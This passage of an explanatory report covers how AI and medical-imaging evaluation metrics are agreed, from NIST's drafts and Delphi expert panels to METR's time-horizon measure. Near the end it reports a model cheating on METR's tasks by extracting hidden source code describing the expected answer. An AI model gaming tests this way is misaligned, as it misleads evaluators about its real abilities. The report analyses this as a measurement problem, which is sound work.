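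The reading is therefore right about interpretation and probably right about propensity. Cost and immature methods explain the other gaps at least as well as disputed concepts do.

### NIST's public drafts

NIST usually develops guidance by publishing a draft and inviting anyone to comment. This is faster than a standards committee's process and more open to people who cannot attend years of meetings. But commenters have no vote, and NIST doesn't need their consent.

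CAISI published its draft on benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March, including on which practices were well established and which were still emerging. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders may find it hard to tell which objections it received and why it accepted or rejected them. ISO and IEC committees, by contrast, have to answer every comment at the committee stage.

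AI 800-2 is voluntary. It gives evaluators a common sequence of steps and a glossary, but they still choose the property to measure, the benchmark and the score they consider acceptable. In a companion publication on statistics, AI 800-3, NIST applied a family of statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three common benchmarks. It found that in many cases the statistical models estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Better estimates can help a buyer judge whether a two-point lead is real, but not whether the questions test what the buyer cares about.

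NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), gives organisations even more freedom. It introduces a four-stage method for building an assessment, with set stages and vocabulary, but lets each organisation choose the concepts and tests that suit its objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) As in a decathlon, a system goes through several "Events". These, together with "Tools", produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

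This flexibility is sensible for a framework meant to cover everything from simple statistical models to AI agents. But two hospitals could each complete a TEVV-Athlon on the same diagnostic program and have no result in common, because one tested its accuracy and the other tested whether doctors used it properly.

NIST has explained why it avoids prescribing particular tests. In a 2025 outline for a proposed standard on the same subject, it moved specific methods to an appendix because they were so diverse and, in some cases, immature. NIST wanted the standard to be an overarching framework that would work alongside ISO and IEC's current and future standards on AI testing. If the methods really are immature, choosing between them early could do more harm than good. But leaving the choice to users gives those with the least expertise little help with the most difficult decision.

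The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, 2026), concerns uplift, one of the subjects that the network left out. It appeared on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February, so none of the practices it proposes will be final before then.

"SI" in the title stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order now requires federal agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US National Institutes of Health, gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one, so it covers even a program that recommends which loans to approve. A reader who goes by the title alone could badly misjudge the draft's subject.

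Anyone who measures uplift has to choose what to compare AI with. Suppose 10 per cent of beginners can complete a laboratory procedure without help, 25 per cent can do it with a search engine and 30 per cent can do it with a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is 20 percentage points compared with no help, but only five compared with a search engine. The second comparison is better for judging what a new chatbot adds, because people can already use search engines. Keller and colleagues list how to choose a suitable baseline among the open questions of measurement science, along with how to measure whether AI helps people do realistic biological laboratory work.

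Evaluators who agreed on a baseline would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

### The case for measuring reliability

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which the researchers who wrote it published themselves, argues that benchmarks measure almost nothing except accuracy and that the guidance should treat reliability as a separate goal. NIST's own framework for managing AI risk already treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthiness.

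The difference is easiest to see with two agents that each complete 70 per cent of 100 tasks. The first always fails the same 30. The second has a 70 per cent chance of completing each task on each attempt. If both run all the tasks five times, the first completes the same 70 every time, while the second completes about 17 of the 100 on all five runs. A company could give the 30 tasks the first agent fails to a person, but it would not know in advance which tasks the second agent would fail.

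The Princeton researchers divide reliability into four dimensions, which they drew from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial control.

| Dimension | Question | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, sequences of actions and resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Performance after faults, changes in data format or rewording |
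| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Its stated confidence compared with its results |
| Safety | How serious are its failures? | Broken rules and the severity of the harm |

They applied twelve metrics to 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults well, such as a failed connection, but had trouble when the same instruction was worded differently.

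The experiment also exposed a problem with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its official answers were wrong, so an agent that was confident and right could look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

They want CAISI to recommend running every task several times, rewording instructions, asking agents how confident they are, and publishing transcripts. They also want evaluators to consider whether a person will supervise the agent. Accuracy of 90 per cent may be enough for an assistant whose work someone checks, but too low for an agent that issues refunds on its own.

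The case for repeated runs is strong because the arithmetic holds for any benchmark. The findings about particular models are less certain. The researchers used few benchmarks and call the findings preliminary, and newer models have since appeared.

The Princeton researchers' definition of reliability is also open to dispute. NIST uses an international definition, roughly the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. An agent that correctly warns that it will fail has still failed under that definition, but it gets credit for predictability under the Princeton definition, which is broader and probably more useful to a hospital deciding when a doctor should step in. An engineer could reasonably reply that self-knowledge and the severity of harm are important but should have their own names. Even the researchers leave safety out of their overall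 reliability score, which combines only the other three dimensions.

NIST does not appear to have responded publicly to the proposal. The network's July document refers readers to the Princeton group's underlying paper only for agentic evaluations, which are outside the document's scope. The document advises evaluators to run each question several times, mainly to reduce uncertainty about the score. The Princeton researchers had objected to the same emphasis in the NIST draft because they want evaluators to report the variation between runs as a result in its own right.

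### A base to build on, or a way round the problem?

Supporters of procedural agreement can point out that evaluators often cannot tell what they disagree about. Suppose one institute finds that a model can break into a computer network and another finds that it cannot. If the first spent a week improving its prompts and the second used the default settings, they may not disagree about the model. Once they match their settings, any remaining dispute is more likely to be about something important. For this reason, AISI expects agreed practices to make evaluations easier to compare.

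Countries can also agree on how to evaluate AI without agreeing on how to regulate it. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a personal opinion published on the OECD's AI policy site, Tiedrich (2026) notes that the EU, China and the United States regulate AI differently, but sees a growing consensus that current evaluations are not good enough and that governments should improve them promptly. Even with mature evaluations, some countries might make them compulsory and others voluntary, but both groups could use the same evidence.

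The opposing argument is that good procedure can make a poor measure look respectable. A developer could define safety as refusing a list of 500 dangerous requests, check the automatic grader against human judgements, publish error bars and report a score of 99 per cent. If it also stated the test's purpose and limits, it could follow most of the network's advice. Readers would still learn little from the score about how the model responds when a user spends three hours trying to persuade it to help. The report would state the test's limits, but most people would see only the score.

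This danger is real, but leaving definitions unstated would make it worse, because people can at least challenge an explicit one. The agreed procedures require developers to write down a definition but give critics no say in it. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that AI evaluators seldom involve the public, and they list how best to do so as an open question.

The argument that governments are avoiding the hard question is most convincing for thresholds, because a government may have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release even if evaluators don't agree. Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the United States uses a largely secret framework to evaluate which advanced models companies may release. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the policy under freedom-of-information law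 and sued to get it. The government produced 132 pages of records, which Marcus says revealed the framework only "very partly".

Canada's argument for withholding dangerous test questions does not justify keeping the whole framework secret. Officials could publish the properties they test and the kinds of result that would block a release without revealing the questions. They might still have reason to withhold an exact cut-off, since a developer who knew it could aim to score just below it.

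The French institute's advice on saving money may be the most practical way to connect procedure with decisions. The institute recommends that evaluators first establish which decision their work will inform, who will make it and what result would change the next step. Evaluators then have to discuss the threshold before they see the score, when nobody knows whom the threshold will favour. For now this is one member's recommendation, and the network's common guidance still leaves the question of priorities open.

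## How do expert panels settle on a metric by voting?

Researchers sometimes ask a panel of experts to vote when they need more specific advice than governments have agreed on and cannot wait years for a standards committee. The usual method is the *Delphi process*, in which experts score a list of statements separately, see how the rest of the panel scored them, and then score them again. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as common in medicine, especially for guidelines on subjects where the evidence is limited, conflicting or absent.

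In an ordinary meeting, junior colleagues may keep quiet after a famous professor speaks. Anonymous scoring makes it harder to defer to rank. Between rounds, panellists learn from feedback whether they are in a minority, and can learn why from written comments. Scoring again lets them change their minds without admitting it in public, and lets the organisers fix statements that panellists misread. Anonymity does not remove all social pressure, though, because someone who learns that ten of the other 12 panellists disagree may give way for that reason alone.

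### A vote on privacy metrics

Outside researchers often cannot see the hospital records they would like to study. One solution is *synthetic data*, which consists of artificial patient records generated by a program that has learned the patterns in real ones. If the program copies the real records too closely, an outsider may still learn something about a real person. There is no standard way to measure this risk, and one survey of privacy technologies described more than eighty metrics.

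For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues ran a Delphi process between February and November 2024. They wrote a background report on existing metrics and turned its conclusions into statements. They looked for experts among the editors of a privacy journal and the committee members of a privacy conference, then added people whom those experts or the organisers recommended. They invited 20 people, of whom 13 joined and answered in every round.

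The panellists scored each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). After each round they received a summary of everyone's scores alongside their own. The organisers used the comments to reword, drop or add statements, so the list shrank from 15 in the first round to 13 in the second and 11 in the third.

The organisers decided in advance to stop when the scores were stable, whether or not the panel agreed, because they did not want to force a consensus. They counted a statement as stable if a statistical test found no significant difference between two successive rounds. With so few panellists, the test could detect only a large shift in opinion. If the organisers corrected for testing 11 statements, at least nine of the 13 panellists would have had to change their scores, mostly in the same direction, for the test to find a significant difference.

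The organisers then measured consensus by the *interquartile range*, the spread of the middle half of the scores. With 13 scores in order, this is the difference between the fourth and the tenth. A range of 1 or less counted as consensus. If the median (the seventh score) was above 3, the panel had agreed with the statement, and if it was exactly 3, the panel had reached "consensus on uncertainty". Under this rule, a statement could pass even if three panellists strongly disagreed with it.

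Ten of the 11 final statements reached consensus on agreement. The table gives the votes on four of them and on the one that failed.

| Final statement, in brief | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare what an attacker learns about people in the data with what the attacker learns about people outside it | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Report the F1 score relative to guessing | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Do not use similarity to real records as a privacy metric on its own | 0 | 2 | 11 |
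| Base metrics on the facts an attacker is likely to know | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Use a relative F1 score of 0.2 as an anchor | 2 | 7 | 4 |

The results do not depend much on how the organisers defined consensus. At least ten panellists (77 per cent) agreed with each of the ten successful statements, so these statements would also have passed under Maier-Hein and colleagues' threshold of more than 75 per cent.

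The panel was willing to reject popular methods. Similarity to real records is the most common kind of privacy metric for synthetic data, but the background report gave a reason to distrust it. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 people records only their sex and whether they are privacy experts. Only four records are possible, so synthetic data will inevitably include copies of real ones. But if the people are spread evenly across the four, about 250 share each record, and copying it identifies nobody.

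Twelve panellists also agreed that evaluators should use current metrics of *membership disclosure* only when those metrics' assumptions fit the attack they are worried about. Membership disclosure occurs when an outsider works out that a particular person was in the real data. Researchers often justify measuring it with the example of an attacker who learns that someone has HIV by working out that their record was in an HIV dataset. However, the usual metrics assume that the attacker picks targets from the same population as the dataset, and so already knows that they all have HIV.

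Pilgram and colleagues simulated how the choice of targets affects an attacker's success at guessing who is in a dataset, using young people in Ottawa and a dataset of 1,000 people with HIV. When the targets came from the city's 2,172 young people with HIV, 46 per cent of the attacker's guesses that someone was in the dataset were right. When they came from all 322,835 young people in the city, 0.3 per cent were right. The attacker did no better than chance in this simple simulation, so the two figures mostly reflect how common members of the dataset were among the targets. Still, an evaluator who assumes an attacker would target any young person in the city, but tests only on those with HIV, would overstate the danger by a factor of about 150.

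### What does a relative F1 of 0.2 mean?

Suppose a hospital runs a drug trial with 100 of its 1,000 eligible patients and publishes synthetic records based on the trial. An attacker who knows a few facts about all 1,000 patients looks for matching synthetic records and guesses that the patients who match took part. The F1 score combines precision (here, the share of these guesses that are right) with recall (the share of real participants that the attacker finds):

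F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Even without the synthetic data, the attacker could guess that everybody took part. Recall would then be 1, and precision would equal *p*, the share of eligible patients who were in the trial. Putting these values into the formula gives the score for a naive guess:

F_naive = 2*p*/(1 + *p*)

Here *p* is 0.1, so F_naive is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The relative score measures how far the attacker gets from this baseline towards a perfect score of 1:

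F_rel = (F1 − F_naive)/(1 − F_naive)

If the attacker names 100 patients and is right about 40, precision and recall are both 0.4, and so is F1. The relative score is (0.40 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or about 0.27. This is above the limit of 0.2, so the hospital should not publish the data. If the attacker had been right about only 34, the relative score would have been just under 0.2 and the data would have passed, but 35 correct guesses would have put it over the limit.

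The baseline is useful because the same F1 can mean different things. If half the eligible patients had been in the trial, guessing that everybody took part would score 0.67, so an attacker who used the synthetic data and scored 0.4 would have done worse than that guess. It is still easy to guess who took part in such a trial, so Pilgram and colleagues recommend reporting the baseline as well.

### Why did the panel accept the metric but not the number?

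The organisers softened the wording of the 0.2 proposal twice, but it did not win more support.

| Round | How the statement described 0.2 | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A level that is "acceptably low" | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | A default threshold | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | A suggested anchor | 2 | 7 | 4 |

The first round included three other numerical thresholds, which the organisers dropped before the final vote. Two of them had the support of seven panellists when they last appeared. Pilgram and colleagues explain in the journal version that the proposed thresholds for *attribute disclosure*, in which an attacker learns a sensitive fact about someone, relied on evidence that was not directly about privacy. Removing them for that reason was sensible, but as a result "ten out of 11" makes the panel look more united than it was. Over the three rounds the panel scored 17 statements,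 counting heavily revised ones as new, and six of them never reached the final vote.

Some of the agreed statements lack the numbers needed to apply them. Twelve panellists accepted a rule that attribute disclosure is unacceptably high only if it exceeds both a relative and an absolute threshold, but the final statement gives neither threshold. Another statement concerns *differential privacy*, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. The parameter ε sets this limit, and lower values give more protection. Eleven panellists agreed that ε is an adequate privacy metric only when it is "close to 0", but Pilgram and colleagues cite researchers who used 0.1, called anything under 3 low, or accepted anything under 10.

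Panellists who doubted the 0.2 anchor gave two main reasons. Some thought any default was inadequate, because the acceptable level depends on the context and people might rely on the number without adjusting it. Others thought there was too little evidence for 0.2 in particular, an objection that further research could answer, unlike the first.

Pilgram and colleagues call for more empirical precedents. These would help if researchers recorded what happened after they released data at different scores. A record of only which limit a team chose is much weaker evidence. For example, if a hundred teams copied 0.2 from the first three papers to use it, their choices would give us no more reason to think the limit was safe.

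The vote fits the pattern in standards committees and government networks, where people agree more easily on how to measure something than on how much of it is too much. Differences in values don't fully explain the vote, though, because some panellists wanted better evidence. The seven neutral votes are also ambiguous. A panellist could have chosen 3 because they thought nobody knows the right number, thought no single number could be right, or had no opinion.

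### Metrics Reloaded

A larger panel handled the choice between metrics differently. Programs that analyse medical images can classify a whole scan, find tumours in it, or outline an organ pixel by pixel. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that competitions between such programs used 97 different metrics over about 15 years. In 24 per cent of 138 competitions held between 2018 and 2022, the choice of metric was based on common practice.

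Common practice can spread mistakes. In 2018, a well-known competition on outlining cells introduced a metric called "Mean Average Precision", which was already the name of a standard metric for detecting objects. The new metric used a different formula for precision, and later influential papers used the same confusing name.

The Metrics Reloaded project started in December 2020 with 30 experts from 25 institutions and grew to 73 experts from 65 institutions. It had six stages, with five workshops and nine surveys before the final vote.

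| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Start | The panel chose the scope, agreed on terms and listed candidate metrics |
| 2. First draft | Expert groups wrote recommendations for different kinds of problem |
| 3. Merging | A core team combined the drafts into decision trees |
| 4. Revision | Panel members and their teams tested the trees |
| 5. Public feedback | 186 researchers answered a survey spread by mailing lists and social media |
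| 6. Final vote | The panel voted on ten components of the framework |

This process used workshops and expert groups, so it was less like a classic Delphi than the privacy study was. Experts could debate technical details that a questionnaire would have missed, but they lost some of the protection of anonymity because people in a workshop know who is speaking.

All ten components passed the 75 per cent rule. For nine of them, at most 7 per cent of voters disagreed in the first round of the final vote. The tenth, on calibration, went through two revisions, after which only one member still disagreed. Some members doubted that calibration was worth measuring by itself. If 10 per cent of a clinic's patients have a disease, a program that gives every patient a 10 per cent risk is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor identify which patients are ill. These members preferred measures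 that also reflect how well a program distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones.

### Why the answer was a procedure

The panel agreed on a series of questions about the problem, and on which metrics suit which answers, rather than on a best metric for medical images. Maier-Hein and colleagues call this series of questions a *problem fingerprint*. The questions include whether the exact boundary matters, how large the objects are, and how reliable the human annotations are.

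One of the questions is about the size of an object because size affects metrics such as the *Dice score*, a popular measure of how well a program's outline matches an expert's. The score is twice the area that the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If a program's only mistake is to miss one pixel, its score drops more for a small structure than for a large one.

| Size of the structure | Dice score |
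|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 2 × 3/(4 + 3) = 0.86 |
| 400 pixels | 2 × 399/(400 + 399) = 0.999 |

The person who drew the reference outline may have been off by one pixel. For the small structure, a difference between 0.86 and 1 could therefore reflect the annotator's error as much as the program's quality. If structures are consistently small and the annotations may be unreliable, the framework no longer recommends overlap measures such as Dice by default. Evaluators can measure the distance between boundaries instead. It may also be better to check whether the program found the structure at all.

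Counting the lesions a program finds requires a different metric from counting the diseased pixels it finds. Suppose a patient has one lesion of 1,000 pixels and two of ten pixels each, and the program finds only the large one. It has found 98 per cent of the diseased pixels but only a third of the lesions. A doctor checking whether a disease has spread would want to know the share of lesions found.

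The choice of metric also depends on the purpose of the analysis. A program that plans radiotherapy needs exact contours so that the beam does not hit healthy tissue, while one that tracks moving cells may only need their centres. Developers should judge the two programs by different metrics, even if both use identical neural networks.

This approach probably made agreement easier, because supporters of rival metrics could accept that each is right in some circumstances. The ISO/IEC report on bias also lists several metrics, but Metrics Reloaded gives users more help in choosing one. It still leaves some choices to the user's preference, for example between Dice and a closely related measure, intersection over union, because the two always rank two outlines of the same structure in the same order. It also doesn't set a minimum score for using a program in a hospital. Maier-Hein and colleagues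 describe their framework as a technical check that may come before clinical tests of patients' outcomes.

### Has practice changed?

A vote is useful only if people act on the result. Maier-Hein and colleagues called dissemination a key remaining challenge. To make their advice easy to follow, they built an online tool that shows users only the relevant questions, and released free code for the recommended metrics. A journal published the framework in 2024.

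The project's first post on Twitter received more than 42,000 impressions, but an impression only means that the post appeared on somebody's screen. Citations would be better evidence of influence, although a researcher can cite a framework and still use a familiar metric. The best test would be to repeat the survey of competitions. If organisers now explain their choice of metric by the features of the problem, and far fewer than 24 per cent rely on common practice, that would suggest a real change, although the field might already have been improving without the project.

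### The organisers' influence

A Delphi panel can vote only on the statements its organisers give it, and the organisers also choose who votes. Khaled El Emam was one of the two researchers who designed the process in the privacy study. He and colleagues had earlier proposed the naive baseline that the panel endorsed, and their paper was one of three precedents for the 0.2 threshold. An expert who favoured a quite different approach to privacy might have written different statements.

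The panel refused to endorse 0.2, which is evidence that it did not simply approve the organisers' proposals. Panellists could also change the statements through their comments. Seven panellists agreed with the first version of one statement, that metrics should use the facts an attacker is likely to know "rather than" complete records. Ten agreed with the final version, under which these facts "can still be all attributes".

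That revision lets an evaluator who uses complete records claim to follow a recommendation that originally opposed the practice. The final wording still makes evaluators responsible for deciding what an attacker would know, which is better than assuming it without saying so. But some of the rise in agreement probably came from weakening the statement. Pilgram and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out forced consensus, since panellists may have wrongly believed that the rounds would continue until they agreed.

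Metrics Reloaded reduced the organisers' influence in two ways. The core team wrote the surveys but did not answer them, and the public survey brought in ideas from outside the panel. Respondents persuaded the panel to add recommendations on calibration and a metric called expected cost, which lets evaluators give some mistakes more weight than others. The metric was known in speech recognition but little used in medical imaging. But the initial panel came from three initiatives that had started the project, and people who answered a survey on social media are not a representative sample of the field.

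### Who was missing?

The privacy panel included no patient representatives or members of ethics committees. Pilgram and colleagues explain that they wanted a technical evaluation of existing metrics, which required people who understood them. They invited experts from privacy and health regulators in six countries to comment on the background report, but these experts did not vote.

This is a good reason to leave patients out of a vote on a mathematical fact, such as whether F1 depends on how common members are, but a weaker one when panellists are voting on whose harm counts. Eleven panellists agreed that attribute disclosure is meaningful only for people whose records are in the data, and that harm to others requires a broader ethical framework. Suppose a synthetic dataset lets an insurer infer that people in a neighbourhood are likely to have a disease. A resident who was never in the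 data could pay more for insurance, but this would not count as a loss of that person's privacy under the metric.

The technical argument for this definition is reasonable, because medical research is supposed to reveal general patterns, and a metric that penalised every accurate prediction would penalise useful knowledge. But other scholars have argued that privacy can belong to groups, and patients might agree with them. A separate panel of patients could have voted on this statement and on the thresholds without judging the formulas.

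All 73 panel members in Metrics Reloaded were researchers. Two-thirds had a technical background, 7 per cent a clinical one and 3 per cent a biological one, and the rest had a mixture. One of the recommended metrics, *net benefit*, measures the benefit of finding a disease and the harm of unnecessary treatment on the same scale. Patients have at least as good a claim as researchers to decide how to weigh the two.

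### Can a panel agree on a bad metric?

Thirteen experts can make the same mistake, especially if they read the same journals and attend the same conferences. The relative F1 score has a weakness that its near-unanimous support could hide. In the hospital example, suppose the attacker names only ten patients and is right about all of them. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.1, so F1 is 0.18, the same as for guessing that everybody took part. The relative score is therefore zero, even though the attacker has correctly identified ten people.

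Pilgram and colleagues discuss this problem and suggest giving precision more weight if an attacker would be satisfied with exposing a few people. With one such weighting, the relative score in this example rises from zero to 0.27. The final statement the panel approved does not mention the choice of weights, so someone who read only the recommendations could miss it.

Maier-Hein and colleagues accept that they had no independent way to prove their recommended metrics were the best. They relied on the Delphi votes, public feedback and trial applications to real problems, all of which depend largely on researchers' judgement. Their strongest defence is that researchers would otherwise often choose metrics out of habit, while a panel at least has to state its reasons where others can challenge them.

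Some of those reasons can be tested, so a panel need not rely on opinion alone. Pilgram and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows every fact in a person's record is the worst case, as many researchers had assumed. They tried all 1,048,575 combinations of 20 attributes in each of ten health datasets and found that the most successful attacks used only some of the attributes. On average, the attacker did worse as the number of attributes increased, because a synthetic record is less likely to match a real person on every detail.

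Two panellists still disagreed with the related statement. One objection in the comments was that deciding what an attacker knows is subjective, which the simulation could not settle. The simulation is good evidence against the worst-case assumption whatever the panel thinks, but the recommendation to let each data holder decide what an attacker knows depends much more on the experts' judgement. Maier-Hein and colleagues plan to update their own framework through shorter Delphi rounds, which would let later panels reverse a recommendation when a test of this kind contradicts it.

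## How does a research community adopt a metric without a vote?

Many of the metrics researchers use most became standard through use, without a vote. Someone publishes a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, other people report their results, and eventually anyone with a new system has to report a result too.

Suppose twenty laboratories have published scores on one test, and then a better test appears. A laboratory that reports only the new test cannot show that its model beats anyone else's, so each laboratory may stay with the old test even if all twenty prefer the new one. Although they use the same test, they may still disagree about what it measures and what score is good enough.

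AI researchers inherited the habit of sharing metrics from speech and language research funded by the US government. In the 1960s the engineer John Pierce accused the field of glamour and deceit, and funding dried up. *Emerging trends* (Church, 2017) recounts how Charles Wayne restarted it in the mid-1980s with a new emphasis on evaluation. Under the *common task method*, as it became known, research groups worked on the same problem with shared data and the same metric, so their sponsor could see who was making progress. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes an early example for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The tests used both recordings from a shared database and "live talkers". Groups had reason to take part because they could compare their results and because DARPA was a source of funding. BLEU, a score for machine translation, and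 SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding, later spread through the same habit.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the *time horizon*, in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

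METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

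Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and the slope *β* determines how quickly success falls each time the tasks double in length. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, the curve gives these values:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 73% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 27% |
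| 4 hours | 12% |

The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 23 minutes, but real models' success rates decline more gradually. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80 per cent horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50 per cent ones, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that the model works for two hours, or that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and their chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, had mixed results on another third and always failed on the rest, so retrying a task in that last group would not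 help.

### How the chart became a yardstick

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR plotted each model's horizon against its release date and added new models as they appeared. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how widely the chart spread. The *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared the trend to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chart also helped start a campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

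Part of the metric's appeal is that it measures task length, and an afternoon's work is easier to understand than a score of 62 per cent on a coding benchmark. Even METR's critics use this unit. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) attacks forecasts based on the chart by comparing them with the length of task that models can complete inside OpenAI and Google.

Most people outside METR only cite its measurements, whereas under the common task method every group ran the test. METR keeps some of its tasks private and makes the measurements itself. Anyone who wanted to replace its chart with one covering the same period would have to run new tasks on models going back to 2019.

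### Criticisms and revisions

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the software tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR accepts much of the complaint about realism. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. Models did worse on messier tasks, and they did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of checking it automatically.

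METR says that the contractors in its human sample have about five years of relevant experience on average and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are therefore skilled, but may not be typical. METR also warns that they come to each task without context, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who already knew the project would probably be faster.

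*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that errors in the human times affect the horizons a good deal but have little effect on the trend. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

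Nguyen and Fithian question the curve's assumption that tasks become harder for AI by the same amount each time the time humans need for them doubles. With data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their alternative curves predicted results better on held-out data. Their finding means that equal distances on the chart do not always represent equal progress, though they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

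METR has revised the measure several times. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, fell from 4.4 times the central figure to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 long tasks. In March METR (2026) reported correcting a modelling mistake. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier models less.

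### Does the time horizon still work for the strongest models?

By early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, which left little evidence about where they would start to fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the number literally. When METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

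In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. Later that month, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to eWeek (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

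That gap comes from the definition of success, so more tasks would not have closed it. Someone asking whether a model can do a programmer's job should count the cheating as failure, since the model did not do the work. A security specialist might see the same attempts as evidence of a dangerous skill, but would need to measure that skill separately, because breaking into a test has little to do with the length of the task the model avoided.

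METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, relying mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. This is an expert judgement based on several kinds of evidence, and readers cannot place it on the chart.

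METR published a new version of the measure on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

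METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, although newer models have risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks like these.

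The measure therefore still gives good evidence that models are improving fast on software tasks with checkable answers. It gives only a rough idea of how capable the strongest models are, and it is a poor guide to how well models do work that requires judgement.

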